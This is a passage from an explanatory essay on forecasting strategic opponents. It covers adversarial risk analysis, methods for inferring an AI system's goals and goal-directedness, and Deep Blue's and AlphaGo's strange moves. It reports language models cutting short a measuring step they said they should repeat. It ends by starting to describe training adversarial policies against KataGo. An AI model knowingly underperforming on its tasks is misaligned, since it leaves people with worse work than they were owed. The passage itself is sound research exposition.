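where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage from a success. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations between these quantities.

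Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the correlation matters. An attacker who wants only to succeed can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing them to 200,000.

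Without further information, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, which has a 60 per cent chance, and uses B if it will and tries A if it won't. An analyst might correctly give B a 60 per cent chance of being chosen and a 60 per cent chance of working, and multiply them to get 36 per cent. The true chance of a successful attack with B is 60 per cent, because the attacker uses B only when it will work. The formula would give the right answer if the analyst set vulnerability at 100 per cent, but to do that the analyst has to consider what the attacker will know.

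Light protection against both plans is now better. Brown and Cox calculate that it saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B alone.

The answer would change again if the attacker had different aims. Suppose the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, and can see the defences but cannot do research. If the defender protects only B, the attacker switches to A and kills an average of 300,000 people.

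| Attacker | Average deaths if the defender protects B heavily | Average deaths if the defender protects both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a success and cannot do research | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Wants a success and can test B in advance | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Wants the most deaths, sees the defences and cannot do research | 300,000 | 120,000 |

Cox recommends working out an attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence with those responses in mind. The last row shows what this involves for one kind of attacker.

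Brown and Cox also argue that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. If the attacker could test both plans, there would be a 28 per cent chance of finding that neither works and not attacking. But every attack that did happen would succeed, so the chance of a successful attack would be 72 per cent. That chance is the same when the attacker can test only B, and lower, at 60 per cent, when the attacker can test neither, so fewer attacks would not mean fewer deaths.

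Publishing an assessment of the risk of attack can make it wrong, whereas forecasting an earthquake does not change the chance of one. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. Only the third-ranked attack can then happen.

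### Adversarial risk analysis

The statisticians David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed a method for such problems in 2009, which they called *adversarial risk analysis*. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that it was meant to avoid the weaknesses of two older approaches. Conventional risk analysis cannot represent an opponent who thinks strategically. Game theory can, but it usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, and know that they know them. The new method takes one side's point of view and treats the opponent's thinking as uncertain:

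1. The analyst lists the possible defences and attacks, and estimates the loss from each combination.
2. The analyst sets out the decision as the attacker would see it, including what the attacker wants, believes and can observe.
3. Because the analyst is unsure about all of this, they give probabilities to different aims and beliefs that the attacker might have.
4. A computer draws one set of aims and beliefs at random and finds the attack that would suit such an attacker best against a particular defence. It repeats this many times for each defence. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the probability of that attack.
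5. The analyst chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss:

$$\min_d \sum_a P(a\mid d)\,L(a,d)$$

$d$ is a defence, $a$ is an attack, $P(a\mid d)$ is the probability from step 4, and $L(a,d)$ is the expected loss if attack $a$ meets defence $d$. If the attacker may learn whether a plan will work, the loss has to be calculated within each draw, because the attacker's choice of a plan is then evidence that it will work.

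This method draws the *attacker* at random, rather than the moves as in the randomised copy, and each attacker then chooses the plan that seems best to them. The resulting attack probabilities may look the same as an expert's direct guesses, but they change when the defences change.

The answer still depends on the analyst's guesses about how the attacker thinks. Suppose an analyst gives the three attackers in the table probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Protecting B heavily then leads to 108,000 deaths on average and protecting both lightly leads to about 125,000, so the analyst should concentrate on B. Another analyst, who gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent, would expect 144,000 deaths from protecting B heavily and about 127,000 from protecting both lightly, and should protect both. Neither set is obviously unreasonable. The attacker may also try to guess what the defender will do,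 and the defender may know this, so the analyst has to decide how many layers of guessing to include.

Records of past attacks may mislead defenders about which method to guard against. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and those of type B only 11 per cent, which suggests strengthening the defences against A. But elite attackers, who succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, had used A for nearly all their attacks. Ordinary attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Better defences against A could therefore push both groups towards B, roughly doubling their success rates.

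Analysts can at least check how much their guesses matter. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) combines accidents and deliberate attacks in one model, and lets the analyst vary the assumptions to see whether the best set of defences stays the same. By its own account, this takes more work than standard methods. Brown and Cox prefer not to assign probabilities to different kinds of attacker, and recommend the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In the table, that means protecting both targets lightly, because the worst figure is then 144,000 deaths instead of 300,000. This method still requires someone to decide which attackers to include in the table.

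## Telling purpose from noise by watching behaviour

A forecaster who plays Kasparov or the randomised copy knows which one they are facing. With an unfamiliar system, the forecaster has to infer this from its behaviour. A run of odd moves could come from a capable agent, a fixed habit or pure noise, and each calls for a different forecast of the result.

The result is the easiest evidence for a weak observer to use. Suppose Kasparov would win 99 per cent of his games against a certain opponent, and the copy would win 1 per cent. If a hidden player is equally likely to be either, one win makes the odds 99 to 1 that it is Kasparov, and the observer doesn't have to judge any of the moves. But results can be slow to arrive, and luck affects them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that the best player in a poker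 game may still lose. An observer who can judge the moves may be able to identify the player before the result is known.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts. In the *design stance*, the observer assumes it will do what its makers designed it to do. In the *intentional stance*, the observer asks what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do in its place. Dennett considers the intentional stance justified when it is useful for predicting behaviour.

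*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the physical and intentional stances using a few examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays the board game Go well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

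### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation, which has three steps:

1. The observer lists mechanical rules, called *devices*. Each rule gives a probability to every possible move, based on what the system has just encountered. The observer gives each rule a starting weight and takes the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules gave to the moves the system made.
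2. The observer lists possible goals and works out the best moves for each one from every position. An *agent* with a given goal plays a best move most of the time and otherwise picks one of the other moves at random. The observer does not know the agent's error rate, so they average over every rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and then over the goals.
3. The observer starts with a 50 per cent probability for each kind of system and applies Bayes' rule:

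$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{P(\text{moves}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{moves}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{moves}\mid\text{device})}$$

A simplified case shows how fast the evidence builds up. Suppose a system on a grid always has four possible moves, exactly one of which is best for a given goal. If it plays the best move $k$ times in $T$ steps, an agent with that goal would produce this exact sequence with probability

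$$\frac{1}{3^{\,T-k}}\times\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

The first fraction is there because each error could have been any of three moves. The second comes from averaging over the error rates.

If all ten moves are best, the formula gives 1/11. There are four equally likely goals, so the observer multiplies this by 1/4 to get 1/44. A walker that picks each move at random would produce the same sequence with probability $1/4^{10}$, about one in a million. The odds in favour of the goal are therefore about 24,000 to 1.

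| Best moves out of ten | Odds for the goal against a random walker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 59 to 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.4 to 1 |

Five best moves out of ten is twice the walker's average, but the odds still favour the walker. It would get at least five right for any particular goal about 8 per cent of the time, and it could match any of four goals by luck. In the last row, a system that never plays the best move looks more like an agent than one that plays it twice. This odd result arises because the formula allows error rates of up to 100 per cent, so always avoiding the best move counts as evidence of an extremely clumsy agent.

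The devices in the paper are much harder to rule out than a random walker. They can react to the system's last move and to which of six kinds of cell is ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. If the ten best moves were all steps in a straight line across open floor, the paper's device formula would give them a probability as high as 1/286, because a habit of continuing in the same direction would explain them. The odds in favour of the goal over a device would then be only 6.5 to 1.

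### What the grid-world trajectories showed

Orseau and colleagues tested the full method on a triangle that moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
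| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple habit would rarely lead there. For the triangle that seemed to switch goals, the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. The odds in the table assume that an agent can occasionally switch goals. If agents never switch, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to 1.

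The random path came out as 92 per cent likely to have come from a device, but neither explanation fitted it well. The path was about 20 times more probable under pure noise than under the device mixture, which includes random movement but divides its probability among many other habits too. An observer who wants to detect noise should therefore list it as a separate possibility.

The calculation also requires the observer to know the best move for every goal. That is easy in a small maze, but a weak chess player cannot work out the best moves in Kasparov's games. To tell Kasparov from the copy, the weak player would have to use a chess program to evaluate the moves or go back to counting wins.

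### When errors and goals can trade places

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) raised the main objection to inferring goals from behaviour. It describes a person by a *reward function* $R$, which scores what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Many different pairs of $p$ and $R$ fit that behaviour, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

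Kasparov, for example, may want to win and be good at it. He may also want to lose and be so bad at losing that he keeps playing winning moves. If $-R$ is the opposite goal and $-p$ is a planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

and the two descriptions agree about every move in every position. He may also want nothing and play by rote, or want only to make exactly the moves that he makes.

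Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few characters to that program, so the false description is about as simple as the true one. Describing a person as playing by rote takes little more than the behaviour itself, so that description is one of the simplest of all.

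A true account of a human being is probably longer, because it has to separate wants from mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this bias in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is longer but don't prove it, and they call the claim a conjecture.

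The argument may prove too much. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and someone could invent silly pairs that fit the data equally well, yet preferring simple laws has served physics well. This may be because the laws of physics really are simple, unlike human biases.

Despite this result, a forecaster can still predict the winner, because two descriptions that agree about every move also agree about who wins. Kasparov's opponent should expect to lose even if Kasparov secretly wants to lose. Which description is true matters to someone who wants to *help* Kasparov, because the two call for opposite kinds of help. It also matters if his errors change. Once a coach has corrected his mistakes, he will win more often if he wants to win, but start losing if he wants to lose.

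### Adding assumptions

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building them into the method.

A common assumption is that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This rules out the idea that Kasparov wants to lose, because he would have to be choosing the worst moves for that goal again and again. The assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake. An observer who treats all mistakes as random will conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke.

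Orseau and colleagues rely on assumptions too. Their four goals were all to reach a balloon, and none was to avoid one.

### Moving the cheese

An observer who can experiment can also test how a system behaves under different conditions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Its example of a non-agent is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper criticises *Agents and Devices* because a method that looks only at what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent.

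They also describe a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse must choose a direction before finding out where it is. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25 per cent of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=70\text{ per cent}$$

and if it heads left, the chance is 30 per cent. Going right could therefore be a plan or a habit. The experimenter can separate the two by changing where the cheese usually is, or how the ice behaves, and giving the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

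| Cheese is usually on the | Ice usually carries the mouse | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The way it chose | 70% | 30% |
| Left | The way it chose | 30% | 70% |
| Right | The opposite way | 30% | 70% |
| Left | The opposite way | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that always turns right fails in the second and third rows. One that heads for the cheese's usual side passes in the second row but fails in the third. Only a mouse that chooses according to where it will end up does well in all four. Blocking a path is a similar test, because a driver who wants to reach the airport will find another road.

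Experiments can reveal beliefs as well as goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a doctor whose patients may have diseases that the observer cannot see. By changing how common a disease is and watching how the doctor's treatments change, the observer can work out how the doctor thinks the diseases are related. In simulations, this method recovered the causal structure accurately even when the decisions were somewhat worse than ideal.

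No experiment can distinguish Kasparov from a player who tries to lose but fails in every situation, because the two always behave the same way. Experiments can still rule out habit and accident as explanations for his play, since these lead to different forecasts as soon as circumstances change.

The definition in *Discovering Agents* also has some awkward consequences. Most AI systems that learn by trial and error stop learning when their training ends, so they carry on as before even if their actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually count the training process as part of the agent. They likewise count a thermostat's designers as part of the agent.

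### Scoring goal-directedness

Recent research tries to measure how goal-directed a system is, especially an AI system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's moves by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They compare a forecast that gives every move the same probability with one that assumes the system pursues the goal with whatever level of competence fits best. The score is the average increase, from the first forecast to the second, in the log probability given to the system's actual moves.

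Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5=0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away. The measure detects a strong connection between behaviour and cheese but doesn't show whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving the score a minus sign when performance is worse than random would fix this.

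They tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score fell as they made the system's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. A low score does not rule out a goal, since the observer may have measured the wrong thing. A high score can also be meaningless, because any system that follows fixed rules gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. The observer therefore has to define the goal by effects on the world and leave the system's actions out of it.

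Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems. In one experiment they generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, found the best behaviour for a randomly chosen set of rewards in half of them, and filled in random behaviour for the rest. Goal-directed systems tended not to stay where they were, and this was the most useful clue. They then fine-tuned versions of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, with feedback on either every token (a word or piece of a word) or only one token per sequence. A classifier could use the versions' internal activity to tell them apart, even on a different set of maths problems. However, Xu and Rivera assumed, but did not test, that sparser feedback makes a language model more goal-directed.

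Both measures can confuse a lack of skill with a lack of purpose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by testing each skill on its own first:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{score of random choices}}{\text{best score its skills allow}-\text{score of random choices}}$$

Suppose a model has to stack two blocks into the tallest possible tower. Random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain over random choices. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

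Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attempted this kind of task in early 2025. They could measure each block any number of times, but every reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. All of them took fewer readings when measuring was the first step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

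This method deals with the objection about goals and errors by assuming that models use their full ability on small tasks. It also tests only for the goal in the instructions. A model whose training rewarded short answers may have been pursuing brevity when it stopped measuring.

The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026, assigns systems levels instead of scores. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), its scale for purpose runs from level 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to level 4, for a system that sustains its own direction in different settings. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to distract is at level 1. The test is a kind of intervention because it includes deliberate attempts to redirect the system.

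### Does it depend on who is watching?

Two papers from 2025 argue that no such measure can be fully objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists four choices that an observer must make before calling something an agent: where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a person's walking stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, and a rock could count as having the goal of rolling downhill. The paper's argument is philosophical and leaves a formal proof to later work.

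Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or anything that stops it being hungry. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. If there are two mice and one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. This is again the problem of separating goals from errors, but it is harder because each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is doing.

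The observer's choices matter, as the triangle that switched balloons showed, but they do not make every description equally good. Somebody who initially thought a random walker 1,000 times more likely than one pursuing the goal would still favour the goal by 24 to 1 after seeing the walker make the best move ten times out of ten. An experimenter can also test many of the finer distinctions, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread. The possible distinctions are endless, but a forecaster needs to settle only those that would change the forecast.

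Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They recommend watching systems in realistic simulations instead, although they accept that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations did not include.

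### Looking inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success studying a network's activity while it worked than Rajcic and Søgaard had studying raw weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to navigate to a goal square in text-based grids, one move at a time.

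The first tests measured only behaviour. The model chose a best move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner. It also succeeded every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key, so they were not simply noise. Given two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

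They then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls. The model therefore seemed to have a rough map of the grid. About 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many of them were sensible given an inaccurate map. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since a square can have more than one best move. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction does not capture all the information the model had.

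The researchers also found traces of plans. They could predict the model's next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time from activity recorded just before it began to reason, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42 per cent before the model reasoned to 66 per cent afterwards, but they found the map harder to recover.

None of this proves that the model used the map to choose its moves. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. They could change the moves only by altering every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer.

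## When a strong player's strange move is a mistake

The perfect judge in the queen-sacrifice example plays the sacrifice only when it works. Real players sometimes misread a position, click on the wrong square or run faulty software. The *slip rate* is how often a capable agent's move comes from error or malfunction instead of its judgement. If a strange move looked bad enough to begin with, even a low slip rate can make it evidence of a mistake instead of evidence that the move works.

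### Adding slips to the sacrifice

As before, the opponent wins 50 per cent of the time after the safe move A. After the sacrifice B, it wins 90 per cent of the time if B is sound and 5 per cent if B is unsound. Now suppose the opponent follows its judgement 98 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between A and B. It will then play B by accident 1 per cent of the time, whether or not B is sound.

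The opponent therefore plays a sound sacrifice 99 per cent of the time and an unsound one 1 per cent of the time. If $s$ is the chance that B is sound, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid B)}{P(\text{mistake}\mid B)}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}$$

The choice of B always multiplies the odds by 99, but the result depends on where they started:

| Chance that B is sound | Chance that the opponent plays B | Share of B moves that are sound | Opponent's chance of winning after B |
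|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.6% | 96% | 87% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 84% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% | 6% |

If the chance that B is sound is the original 5 per cent, seeing B is still bad news for the forecaster. If it is 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent of B moves are slips, so seeing one is very good news. B changes from bad news to good news at 1 per cent, where the chance that it is sound equals the chance of reaching it by a slip.

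A forecaster who assumes that the opponent never makes a mistake will expect to lose 90 per cent of the time in every row. That figure is nearly right for the first row but 15 times too high for the last.

For the less plausible moves, the size of the surprise doesn't help much in judging whether the move was sound. The last two rows differ tenfold in how likely B was to be sound, but the surprise is 6.5 bits in one and 6.6 in the other, because slips keep the probability of B being played from falling below 1 per cent.

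The forecaster needs to know how often the opponent would play this particular move by mistake. If there were 40 legal moves and a slip were equally likely to produce any of them, a 2 per cent slip rate would give each move a 0.05 per cent chance of being played by a slip, and the turning point would fall to about the same figure. Misjudgements are less evenly spread, because players who make them tend to choose moves that look tempting. Slip rates also vary with circumstances, such as how much time a player has left.

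### Deep Blue's bug in game 1

Deep Blue made two well-known errors in its 1997 match with Kasparov, one in each of the first two games. Many accounts merge them into a single story.

In the first game, on 3 May, Deep Blue was bound to lose to Kasparov eventually. On its 44th move, the machine moved a rook to a useless square (44...Rd1 in chess notation), and it lost one move later. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it play a different one at the last second.

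In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion among chess programmers, Hyatt at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. Another member then quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to Hsu, the machine had intended to play 44...Rf5, and a programmer fixed the bug that night. The bug involved how the program managed its time, and it had already made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game.

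Hyatt accepted the correction. But a third member pointed out that his earlier analysis had allowed for the possibility that 44...Rd1 was the best move Deep Blue could find, which would have meant it was searching extremely deeply. Anyone who rules out a slip has to explain the move by the player's judgement, and the worse the move looks, the more foresight they have to credit the player with.

Campbell thinks Kasparov may have made this mistake. He heard that Kasparov's team had stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. The statistician Nate Silver made the theory famous in *The Signal and the Noise*. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, repeats Silver's suggestion that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost the second game as a result. Campbell said he did not know whether his theory was true. Kasparov's spokesman, Mig Greengard,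 asked Kasparov about it, and Kasparov called it ridiculous and said the move had not affected his later play.

There is good evidence that the bug occurred, but very little that it influenced Kasparov. His own account isn't conclusive either, since he was explaining his own defeat, but the second game gave him better reasons than the bug did to overrate the machine.

### Kasparov's resignation in game 2

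The next day, Kasparov offered Deep Blue a chance to win pawns with its queen, but taking them would have let his own pieces become active. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) quotes the grandmaster John Nunn, who observed at the time that most chess programs took the pawns immediately. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then used a bishop to stop Kasparov's counterplay (37.Be4). Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused IBM of cheating.

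These moves came from Deep Blue's calculation. In its log for move 37, which Hyatt reproduced, the queen move ranked first until the program searched one step deeper. The queen move's score then fell from 55 to 32, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, made the same switch. Albert Silver found that three leading programs of 2015 all favored the exchange of pawns on move 36. One of them, Komodo, also rated moving the queen first highly, as long as the bishop move followed.

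Seven moves later, Deep Blue made a real mistake with its king (44.Kf1). Kasparov did not notice, and resigned after the machine's next move. His friends told him the following morning that he could have forced a draw. He could have moved his queen to e3, let Deep Blue take his bishop, brought up a rook, and then given perpetual check.

Greengard explained that Kasparov did not believe the computer would allow such a thing. He would have tried it against a human opponent, thinking a miscalculation was possible. In effect, after seeing two very strong moves, he assumed the computer had no chance of making a mistake.

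A weak player facing Kasparov has little choice but to trust Kasparov's judgement. Kasparov was strong enough to check the drawing line himself, but he relied on the machine's strength instead of calculating. He also had nothing to lose by playing on, because resigning scores zero and even a 2 per cent chance that the machine had made a mistake was better than that.

The draw would have tied the match at 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same, since Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½. Campbell said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that even before the final game, he had thought a drawn match the most likely result. The machine normally looked only six to eight moves ahead for each side, though it could go beyond 20 in some lines.

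### What "one in 10,000" meant

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In game 2, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally thought that this type of move gave away too much territory, but AlphaGo won the game. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

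Lee won game 4 after an equally unexpected 78th move, in which he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. Accounts of the match often give both moves a probability of one in 10,000. A forecaster would need to know who made that estimate and which player it was about.

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of games between human experts, and one of its neural networks, the *policy network*, gave probabilities to moves. The figure therefore describes how people play, and AlphaGo's own chance of playing the move must have been far higher. A randomised copy built from the forecast of human play would make the move about once in 10,000 such positions.

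Lee is human, so for move 78 the same kind of figure was a forecast for the player who actually moved. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (Solomon), a discussion among Go players, one member recalled Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying in an interview that AlphaGo had given Lee's move less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. The member guessed that the number came from the policy network. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, an online history of the project, now gives the figure for both moves without mentioning humans, which hides the difference.

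Neither figure measures whether the move was good. Solomon argued that AlphaGo had a better reply to move 78, one point away from the reply it chose, which would have left Lee worse off. He still thought move 78 was Lee's best move, because it was the most complicated and the most likely to cause an error. Another member had heard that two top professionals had found variations that favoured Lee, but Solomon found no discussion of the better reply in their videos. Moves 37 and 78 both carried about 13.3 bits of surprise by the reported figure, but a later program's analysis supports move 37, while move 78 may have worked only because AlphaGo answered it badly.

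The low probability may help to explain AlphaGo's bad answer. AlphaGo mostly searched moves that its policy network rated as likely, so it had probably examined few continuations after the wedge. It then replied in about a minute, its usual time, whereas a human player would normally stop to think after such a surprise.

### AlphaGo's strange moves in games 4 and 5

AlphaGo also had a *value network*, which estimated its chance of winning. NPR (2016) reported Hassabis's account that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when the value network still put its chances at around 70 per cent, and that the estimate did not plunge until move 87.

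From then on, AlphaGo played some moves that made no sense to human experts. According to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. Their hesitation was reasonable, because AlphaGo had won the first three games and several of its strange moves that week had turned out well.

This time the moves were errors. Kierulf (2016), who wrote the Go program SmartGo, explains in *Wishful Thinking* how AlphaGo's method could have produced them. He singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer. AlphaGo's search estimated a move's value by averaging over many simulated continuations, and in some of them the opponent ignored the threat, even though no professional would.

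Suppose that AlphaGo is losing and its best sensible move gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning. A threat will win for certain if Lee ignores it, but will leave only a 6 per cent chance if he answers correctly. If the search spends a tenth of its simulations on replies that ignore the threat, it will value the threat at

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.06=15.4\text{ per cent}$$

and prefer it to the sensible move. Its real chance is 6 per cent, because Lee will answer.

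Errors of this kind appear when the program is behind and no sound move offers much hope, rather than at random, so a forecaster should assume a higher slip rate for a losing AlphaGo than for a winning one. The commentators could not easily do this because they could not see the value network's estimate, which would itself have misled them for eight moves. The decisive mistake may not have looked strange, since An Younggil, a professional watching the game, said he had not noticed the better reply to the wedge.

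In game 5, AlphaGo seemed to blunder again. *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the game by the European champion Fan Hui, describes how its 58th move let Lee kill a group of its stones. Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He concluded that the program, which had been confused in game 4, was not confused this time.

A steady estimate is weak evidence on its own, because the estimate had also stayed high just after the losing move in game 4. The rest of this game supports Fan's conclusion better. The dead stones later proved useful elsewhere on the board. AlphaGo's estimate rose from 56 per cent at move 26 to more than 70 per cent at move 68 and 92 per cent at move 144, and AlphaGo won the game.

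Fan still calls the move foolish if the aim is to find the best play, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. The move may therefore have been a mistake that did not change the winner, like Deep Blue's rook move in a game that was already lost. Fan also suspects that the unexpected gain made Lee overconfident and led him to play too cautiously on move 79, perhaps the move he regretted most in the match. Lee may have underestimated AlphaGo, whereas Kasparov overestimated Deep Blue after its strange moves.

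### Weak play that beat superhuman programs

A program can beat every human and still make serious mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes *superhuman* play, which beats people or strong programs, from *perfect* play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. It studies the difference in Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for a solver to check the moves. Nobody can check every position in Go, but an opponent can search for positions a program gets wrong.

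Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker in three main steps:

1. The attacker played many games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn. It started with old, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones when it was winning often enough.
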